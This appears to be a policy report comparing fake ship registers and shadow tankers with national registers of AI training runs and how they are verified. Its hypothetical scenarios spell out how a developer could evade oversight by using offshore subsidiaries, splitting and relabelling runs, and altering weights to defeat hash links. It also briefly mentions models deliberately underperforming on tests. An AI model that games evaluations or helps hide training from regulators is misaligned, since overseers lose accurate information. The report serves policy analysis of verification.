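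An owner whose ship no register will accept can keep flying a flag after the registration has ended, or buy a certificate from a fake register. In July 2025 the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List traced 21 fake registers and crew-certification bodies to a single web domain (Lloyd's List's *Massive fraudulent flag operation linking over 20 separate fake sites uncovered*). One claimed to represent Malawi, which is landlocked and has no international ship register. This fake register had registered four tankers when the newspaper exposed it on 19 June. Malawi's government then warned the IMO and the website closed, but within a month 40 tankers were flying the flag. One of them had come from a fake Guyanese register and soon moved to a fake Angolan one.

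A false flag voids a ship's insurance, so taxpayers on the nearest coast may have to pay for an oil spill. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* adds that no classification society vouched for 356 of the 529 ships on the IMO's list in early 2026.

The worldwide count of falsely flagged ships has risen, although false flagging has become less common in the Russian trade. The table uses IMO figures from Lloyd's List, The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026) and Schuler. It also includes a narrower count from Raghunandan and Wickenden and from CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026).

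| Date | IMO count, all falsely flagged ships | CREA count, Russian shadow fleet only |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 15 |
| July 2025 | 306 | – |
| October 2025 | – | 101 |
| End of 2025 | 470 | – |
| Mid-2026 | 580 | 45 |
| November 2026 | 587 | – |

Iran's oil trade probably explains much of the difference. The Maritime Executive cites an estimate by Windward, a maritime data company, that 62% of the roughly 430 tankers in that trade fly false flags. That is about 270 ships, most of which don't need to pass through European waters, where navies and coastguards have been detaining tankers.

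### The permanent number

The IMO introduced its ship numbers in 1987. According to IMO guidance, a ship's seven-digit number appears on its certificates and stays the same through every change of name, owner and flag. In September 2025 France detained a tanker called the Boracay. It returned to service in January 2026 as the Phoenix, under a Russian flag, but anyone who looks up its IMO number can see that it is the same ship.

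A ship keeps its IMO number when it is renamed, so a new name, the easiest disguise, does not hide its history. The number is less useful against owners who use shell companies. Companies also have permanent IMO numbers, but a new company has no history to find.

An owner can also use a number that doesn't belong to the ship. Lloyd's List saw dozens of forged certificates with the numbers of ships that had been scrapped, had never existed or were sailing under another flag. An official could catch a scrapped ship's number by looking it up, but the number of a law-abiding tanker of about the same size and age would pass that check.

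### The central database

Anyone can search the IMO's database by ship. If a country confirms that a ship is not on its register, the IMO marks the ship's entry "false flag". Port officials, insurers and oil buyers can then see the fraud without writing to that country.

The marks appear late, however. When 40 tankers were flying the fake Malawian flag, the database listed only 26 of them under that flag. The mark also lapses when the ship gets a new flag. After Zimbabwe told the IMO that the tanker Range Vale's papers were fraudulent, the ship continued under the flag of Sierra Leone, the Institute for Security Studies reports.

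Worse, the forgers got into the database themselves. Lloyd's List's *Malawi becomes latest fraudulent registry as fake fleet grows 170%* found the fake register listed there as Malawi's official contact for ship certification. Each country updates its own contacts through a secure login, and Malawian diplomats in London did not know how the entry had got there. Lloyd's List later found a fake Mozambican authority listed in the same way. An official who wrote to the listed contact to check a certificate would have reached the forgers. The IMO says it has since reviewed account requests more thoroughly.

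Registers can also check with one another directly. Under IMO's voluntary *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), a register should demand proof that the previous register has removed a ship before granting it permanent registration, and a country asked to confirm a removal should answer promptly. Such a request is a federated query, and it would expose a forged removal certificate as long as the official sent it to the real register.

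Twelve open registers share a database that shows when one of them removes a sanctioned ship. This makes it harder for the owner to move the ship to another member, but the owner can still apply to a register outside the group. Demand from owners seems to create lenient registers. Raghunandan and Wickenden identified six registers that had flagged no Russian oil tankers before the invasion of Ukraine and had 162 shadow ships between them by September 2025.

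### Inspection in port and at sea

Officials can board a foreign ship in their own port, compare its papers with its condition and detain it if it is unsafe. They can find problems that no database records, such as a corroded hull, an untrained crew or a number on the ship that differs from the one on its certificate. Port authorities also pool their results. One group of authorities, the Paris MoU, used its members' inspections to name 13 flags with the worst safety records in 2015–2017, according to Lloyd's List. Inspectors can then check ships with those flags first.

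Owners evade these inspections by avoiding strict ports. A tanker can load in a Russian port on the Baltic and sail past Denmark and France to India without stopping. About two-thirds of the Russian oil that falsely flagged ships carried in September 2025 passed through the Danish Straits and the English Channel. Tankers can also transfer their cargo to another ship at sea.

Warships normally may not board another country's merchant ship on the high seas, but they may board one that they reasonably suspect has no nationality, and a false flag is grounds for that suspicion. European and British authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in the first half of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. *CREA* attributes the fall in false flags in the Russian trade to detentions.

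Many of the owners then switched to a safer flag, Russia's. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 ships joined the Russian register, and 56% of them had flown at least one false flag after being sanctioned. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) points out that a genuine Russian flag removes the best legal ground for stopping these ships. Russian warships have also begun to escort some shadow tankers.

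A flag state may neglect its duties even when a ship's registration is genuine. In March 2026 the Arctic Metagaz, a Russian-flagged gas carrier, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board and drifted for more than a month. Russia mounted no salvage operation, leaving Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the wreck.

Boarding a ship does not always stop it either. On 1 December 2026 Spanish commandos on an EU mission boarded the tanker Soufia 1 off Oman. The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean* reports that the mission confirmed the ship had no flag and let it sail on. In July another EU mission had boarded the South Star, which docked in Tunisia two days later. The Maritime Executive's *EU Inspects Sanctioned Tanker as It Increases Pressure on Shadow Fleet* says such checks only add data about ships already known to be under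 sanctions. This is fair about the effect on the voyage but a little harsh otherwise, because copies of the papers could help investigators find the forgers.

### Tracking by radio and satellite

Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The signal includes a nine-digit number whose first three digits indicate the flag state, according to Lloyd's List's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries*. Analysts anywhere can compare the signal with the registers. In the second quarter of 2026, Windward tracked 275 tankers broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent register.

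A crew can switch off its ship's AIS signal or broadcast another ship's identity. The tanker Reinel disappeared from AIS for nearly a day off North Korea before it adopted a fake Malawian flag, according to Lloyd's List's *Landlocked Malawi latest flag targeted by sanctioned tankers*. Equipment also fails, so a gap in the signal justifies a closer look but does not prove a crime.

Satellite images can show a tanker where no ship is broadcasting its position, and analysts can compare its length and deck with photographs of known ships. But the images don't show who owns the ship or whether its insurance is valid.

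### Why a shared list needs an inspector

A tanker can carry forged papers with the number of a law-abiding ship. A port official who looks up the number will find a real ship with a real flag and no sanctions. Tracking might reveal the fraud if both ships broadcast the same number from different places, but not if the law-abiding ship is in a shipyard with its signal off. If tracking does not reveal the fraud, an inspector has to board the tanker and compare the number on its papers with the one on its hull. The inspector also needs a list of international registers, because a Malawian certificate looks plausible to anyone who does not know that Malawi has no such register. The inspector's government must then be willing to detain the tanker.

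Pooling all the registers in one database would not change this. Owners could also still choose a lenient register if national officials kept deciding which ships to admit, as they do for accounts in the EU's merged carbon registry.

### A developer that trains abroad

An AI developer could use a lenient register in much the same way. Suppose Ostrel wants to train Tern-3 without telling country A. It sets up a subsidiary, Linden Compute, in country D and rents chips there. Linden truthfully registers the model with country D, which asks only for a company name and a fee. When officials in country A ask about Ostrel, country D truthfully answers "no hit". A shared company code would help only if country D had also recorded who owns Linden.

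If governments recognised one another's registrations, country D's register would become more attractive. But country B could still examine Tern-3 when Linden offered it to the electricity company, whichever country had registered it, and block its use if the records were missing, much as port inspectors do with ships. Governments should expect several countries like D. These countries would earn little in fees from so few developers, but a new data centre might be worth far more to them than a tanker's registration.

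This remedy is weaker for models than for ships. A tanker has to enter a port to deliver its oil, but Ostrel could keep Tern-3 for internal use or sell access to it over the internet from country D. A permanent number works for ships because there is only one of each. Anyone who obtains Tern-3's weights can copy them, alter the copy slightly and give it a new name, and the copy has no physical mark showing the old number.

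Officials in country B could test a model remotely, without sending a navy, but they could not check the size of its training run that way. A surveyor can measure a ship's hull 20 years after it was built, whereas the chips that trained Tern-3 are used for other work as soon as the run ends. Satellite images can show the data centre, but not what its chips are calculating.

The law also gives foreign officials less access to data centres than to flagless ships. Warships can board a flagless tanker on the high seas because those waters belong to no country. Every data centre on land is in some country's territory, so officials from country A could not enter the one in country D without D's permission, even if they distrusted D's register.

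## Training-run registers when developers or states have reason to lie

Officials who cannot enter a data centre abroad have to start from what its users declare. The European Union requires developers to declare large training runs. The United States did too, under a 2023 executive order that was later revoked. California, where several of the largest developers are based, regulates models above a certain size but does not require developers to report the training run itself.

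### What developers have to declare

President Biden signed the American order on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the Tern-2 example. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

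| Rule | Threshold | What officials receive about a run |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Plans, security measures and test results |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The estimated number of operations and the method behind it |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | No notice of the run |

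Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They give the number to two significant figures, so Ostrel would report 3.6 × 10^25 for Tern-2. Developers whose estimate is below the threshold have to keep counting, even after they release the model.

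The European Commission (2025) also explains which computation developers must count. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training data and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation behind all 100. If it merges the weights of several models, it must count the training of each. But if it uses distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger "parent" model, it can leave out the parent's training. Ostrel could therefore distil a small model with 0.8 × 10^25 operations and not have to give notice of it, although much of the model's ability came from a far larger run. Ostrel would have to give notice of the parent if it sold the parent in the EU, but perhaps not if it only used it internally.

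The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, which is three times the margin that McKernon and colleagues proposed. A developer that declares just under 10^25 may have used almost 1.3 × 10^25, and officials would struggle to prove that it underestimated on purpose.

The enforcement powers the European Commission gained in August 2026 include fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it can also designate a model it discovers without the developer's notification, and that it must publish a list of the models it considers to carry systemic risk. Foreign officials could see from the list that the Commission has a file on Tern-2 without having to ask.

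By contrast, California's threshold in SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good results. The law applies as soon as a developer starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but the developer does not have to disclose that it has started. It publishes a report when it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, so officials may learn of an unreleased model from these summaries.

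SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but does not specifically mention false figures for computation. From 2027, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who meets them. At present, outsiders mostly cannot verify a developer's count of operations.

### Capable models below the threshold

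AI companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that these models include some that set new performance records. In a clarification linked from *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic said the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is not low merely because the company left out the later stages of training.

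A register with a 10^26 threshold would therefore have had no entry for most of the year's Claude models. One with the EU's threshold of 10^25 would have had more, but how many more is unclear, because Kaplan said many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 and did not give a figure for each. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

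McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. That claim is hard to check without OpenAI's training figures. The threshold may not have mattered much, since California's definition of an incident would probably have excluded the breach anyway.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 helps only for a limited time. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight or nine months, as in the estimates McKernon and colleagues cited, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 to 30 months (log₂ 10, or 3.3 halvings). Governments would then have to lower the threshold again, and each reduction covers more small developers.

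backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion: international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may fail, because developers could soon build dangerous models on chips that nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied that Kaplan's wording leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26. Nesov's own estimates of their size are guesses, but the distinction is important. If the most dangerous abilities still appear first in very large runs, a register of those runs would give officials some warning before smaller developers catch up.

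Officials could record a measure other than computing operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without changing that number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports his figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit based on loss would have stopped it first, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of abilities (149 against 137).

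Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside evaluators with access to companies' internal work. Test results are better evidence of danger than a count of operations. But officials can get them only once there is a model to test, and a developer that wants its model to fail a test might not prepare it fully. Officials can check the count against records of chips and electricity held outside the company, so it makes sense to register both the count and the test results.

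### A run split between three countries

Suppose Ostrel wants to train a new model, Tern-4, with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and every country has a threshold of 10^26. Ostrel performs 0.5 × 10^26 operations in country A, copies the half-trained model to country C for another 0.4 × 10^26, and finishes with 0.3 × 10^26 in country D. Each country sees a run of at most half the threshold. Moving the model is easy because, at two bytes per parameter, one the size of Tern-2 takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk.

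The split does not change Ostrel's legal duty where the law counts all the training that went into a model, as in the EU and California, but no single authority can see that the duty applies. A threshold of 10^25 would make splitting much harder, because all three parts exceed it and Ostrel would need at least 12 parts to keep each one below it.

In a pooled database, an analyst could simply add the three figures. Separate registers can calculate the same total without showing one another their figures, by a technique called secure addition. (Private set intersection would tell them only that they all list Tern-4.) In units of 10^25, country A has 5, country C has 4 and country D has 3. They ignore everything except the last two digits of each sum:

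1. Each register breaks its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it. Country A picks 37, 91 and 77. They add up to 205, and the last two digits are 05.
2. Each register keeps one of its numbers and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each register adds the three numbers it now holds and announces the last two digits.
4. Everyone adds the three announcements.

| | Number for A | Number for C | Number for D |
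|---|---|---|---|
| From A, which has 5 | 37 | 91 | 77 |
| From C, which has 4 | 58 | 13 | 33 |
| From D, which has 3 | 20 | 64 | 19 |
| Announced sum | 15 | 68 | 29 |

The announcements add up to 112, so the total is 12, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Tern-4 is over the threshold.

Country D received only 77 from country A, and would have been just as likely to receive it if A's figure had been 1 or 8. D can subtract its own 3 from the total to learn that A and C have 9 between them, but not how much each has. But if A and C shared their figures with each other, they could work out D's.

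With only two registers, the total reveals each register's figure to the other. If country A has 5 and the total is 9, country C must have 4. Better cryptography cannot prevent this, because anyone who knows the total and one of the figures can subtract. The registers could instead use a more complex calculation that reveals only whether the total is above 10. That would leak less each time, but country A could repeat it with different false figures. If C's figure is a whole number from 0 to 9, four well-chosen queries are enough to find it. The registers would therefore need the same query limits and audits as for lists of names.

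Secure addition also works only if officials know which figures to add. Suppose Ostrel's subsidiary in country D, Linden Compute, registers the last part of the Tern-4 run as a separate model called Larch-1. When the registers add up the operations for Tern-4, officials in country D enter 0. The total comes to 0.9 × 10^26, below the threshold, although every official has told the truth and every calculation is correct. A pooled database would have the same gap. An analyst using it might notice that Larch-1 began the day after the run in country C ended, but only if they were looking for such a link.

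Registers could try to link the parts by recording a hash of the model's weights at the start and end of every run. If the run in country D started from the file that the run in country C produced, the hash from the end of C's run would match the hash from the start of D's. This would link the runs of a careless developer, or of an honest one that used two names. Ostrel could defeat it by changing one weight very slightly before the move, which would produce a completely different hash.

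### Evidence that does not come from the developer

Officials therefore need ways to find undeclared runs and to check declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in the same way. For declared runs, inspectors have to check how the developer produced the model and whether it has the properties the rules require. To find undeclared runs, they have to account for all the work done in known data centres and make sure that there are no hidden ones.

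A weakness in any of these checks weakens the whole system, because a developer can choose how to cheat. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a developer determined to cheat would hide a data centre.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a developer could get round it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips a company bought | Rent them, or buy through a front company or smugglers | Sellers have the records; coverage is patchy |
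| Cloud customer records | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | Rent through a subsidiary | Cloud companies have them; officials need legal access |
| Power use | Whether a data centre was busy | Say the chips were doing other work | Ordinary meters exist; precise sensors are a proposal |
| Inspections and interviews | Whether the chips are there, and what staff say about them | Refuse entry or coach the staff | Possible now, with consent or legal powers |
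| Whistleblowers | Hidden runs and false figures | Use a small, loyal team | Possible now |
| Hardware logs | What the chips calculated | Tamper with the chips | Mostly a proposal |

Chip sales are a good starting point because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. At the per-chip speed in the Tern-2 example, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 takes about 3,200. The smaller run still fits what Baker and colleagues mean by large-scale computing, which is thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Their methods would therefore still be of some use if frontier models needed only a tenth of the old threshold, but a developer would have far fewer chips to hide.

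Sales records don't include chips that a developer rents. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who train large models, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order. A cloud company's records can be very good evidence. If country C's largest provider charged Ostrel for 6,000 chips for 65 days, officials can calculate that those chips could have performed about 1.35 × 10^25 operations. If Ostrel had declared only 0.9 × 10^25 for the whole of Tern-2, officials could use the bill to show that the declaration was wrong.

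If Ostrel had declared 2 × 10^25 instead, the bill could not show whether that figure was true, because it sets only a minimum. Officials would have to find out how Ostrel used the other 10,000 chips in country A. Electricity records could help a little. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, all 16,000 draw 24 megawatts. A steady load of that size for 65 days would show that the chips were in use. But answering customers' questions also takes a lot of power, and Ostrel could say that it used the chips mostly for that.

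Baker and colleagues would answer that excuse by making the developer account for everything its chips did. Proposals to limit how much computation companies spend on improving their models face a similar problem. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) warn that companies may relabel such work to escape a limit, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that advances AI. A register could likewise count chip time as training if Ostrel cannot explain it.

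Checking a developer's explanation is the hard part. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a detailed transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would rerun parts of the training of their choosing and compare the results with the saved copies. They would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

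Inspectors could detect a secret training run by checking a random sample of chips. If Ostrel secretly used 1,000 of its 16,000 chips for another model, and inspectors checked 50 at random, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000 (1 − (15/16)^50). The larger the secret run, the fewer chips they would need to check. This works only if the chips record their work accurately and Ostrel cannot choose which ones the inspectors see.

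Baker and colleagues combine Shavit's approach with several others. Security features in the chips could log their activity. Separate devices could intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. Inspectors could also re-run part of the declared work and use precise power sensors to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. They would do the re-runs in small data centres that both sides had secured, so that neither could fake the result or steal the model.

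None of this equipment was ready when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Some chips already had useful security features, but a determined government could still have got round them. The researchers, who also interviewed 18 experts, thought each problem they had identified could be solved, but that this would take substantial research, pilot projects and attempts to break the systems. One advantage of devices outside the chips is that data centres could add some versions to hardware they already own.

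For now, people are the best source of evidence about what chips were used for. A run with thousands of chips involves many engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well the people interviewed can lie. Intelligence agencies could find a hidden data centre without anyone's consent, but they might be unwilling to show other countries how they found it, and those countries would then have to take the accusation on trust.

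### Making a declaration hard to change

A developer or a government might also alter a declaration once an investigation begins. Hashes can prevent this cheaply, and need no new hardware.

When Ostrel files its entry for Tern-2 in country A, it sends a hash of the entry, called a commitment, to country B. If officials in country B later obtain the entry, they can hash it and see whether it has changed. Ostrel should add a long random number to the entry before hashing it, to stop anyone from finding the declared compute by hashing every possible value. A developer that declares compute to two significant figures has only 90 possible values between 10^25 and 10^26.

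An append-only log extends this to a whole register. The code for each new entry also depends on the code before it. A toy version can use a simple rule: multiply the previous code by 7, add the new figure and keep the last two digits. Suppose a register records three runs of 36, 12 and 50, in units of 10^24 operations, and somebody later changes the first to 9:

| | Code after run 1 | Code after run 2 | Code after run 3 |
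|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 36, 12, 50 | 36 | 64 | 98 |
| Altered: 9, 12, 50 | 9 | 75 | 75 |

Anyone who kept the final code, 98, can tell that something earlier has changed. Someone could easily find another change that still gave 98 under this toy rule, but no practical way is known to do that with a modern hash function.

Other countries have to keep their own copies of the codes. If country A held the only copy, its officials could rewrite the log and recalculate every code. They might also show one version to country B and another to country C. B and C could discover this only by comparing their codes. The administrator of a pooled database could do the same things, so every member should be sent the latest code.

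These methods cannot detect an initial lie, but they stop Ostrel from changing its declaration later. If it declares 0.9 × 10^25 operations for Tern-2 and country C then produces the cloud bill, Ostrel cannot claim to have declared 3.6 × 10^25 all along. Commitments work better when combined with inspections. If Ostrel has to commit to copies of the model during training, before it knows which parts of the run inspectors will repeat, it cannot prepare a convincing version of only those parts afterwards.

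### When a government protects its own developer

Suppose country A knows that Ostrel's declaration is false and defends it anyway. A pooled database could contain both country A's entry for Tern-2 and the cloud bill from country C, and software could flag the contradiction even if nobody suspected Ostrel. Country A could not withdraw its entry. This is an advantage over separate registers, where an official would have to ask both countries the right questions and country A could delay or give a false "no hit".

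But officials in country A can also read the pool. If they see the bill from country C before they file Ostrel's figure, they can tell Ostrel to declare 2 × 10^25, a false figure that fits the evidence. In a federated design, country C could withhold the bill until country A had answered. Either design can remove this problem with commitments. Country A deposits a hash of its declaration, country C deposits a hash of its evidence, and they reveal the contents only after both hashes are in. This makes a pool slightly slower, since analysts cannot see the records until both sides have committed.

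If all of Ostrel's chips were in country A, no other country would have a bill to compare. The chip maker's sales records would show foreign officials roughly how much computation was possible, but not how much Ostrel used for Tern-2. To find that out, inspectors would have to enter the data centres. Neither a shared database nor a right to query includes a right of entry, so the countries would have to agree on inspections separately.

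Governments keep national accounts of their uranium and plutonium and report them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has the right to check them. Its inspectors visit, measure the material, check seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the accounts. If they find an apparent violation, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council. If a government refuses to cooperate, others can treat the refusal as a sign that it is hiding something. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one that the agency uses.

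The arrangement is hard to classify as pooled or federated, because each country keeps its own accounts but also reports to the agency. An AI inspectorate could work with either kind of registry. It would need to see the relevant records and enter the data centres, but it could examine a developer's most sensitive files on site and take away only the result.

After the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was regularly inspecting its declared material. Since 1997, governments have been able to sign an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where a government has declared no nuclear material. An AI agreement that allowed inspectors to visit only registered data centres would repeat the earlier mistake, because developers or states could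 hide training runs in unregistered ones.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because uranium can be weighed and leaves traces that a laboratory can detect years later, whereas a training run leaves files that Ostrel can delete. The nuclear precedent is also weakest for the countries that matter most here, the United States and China. Both are recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept IAEA inspections only at sites they volunteer.
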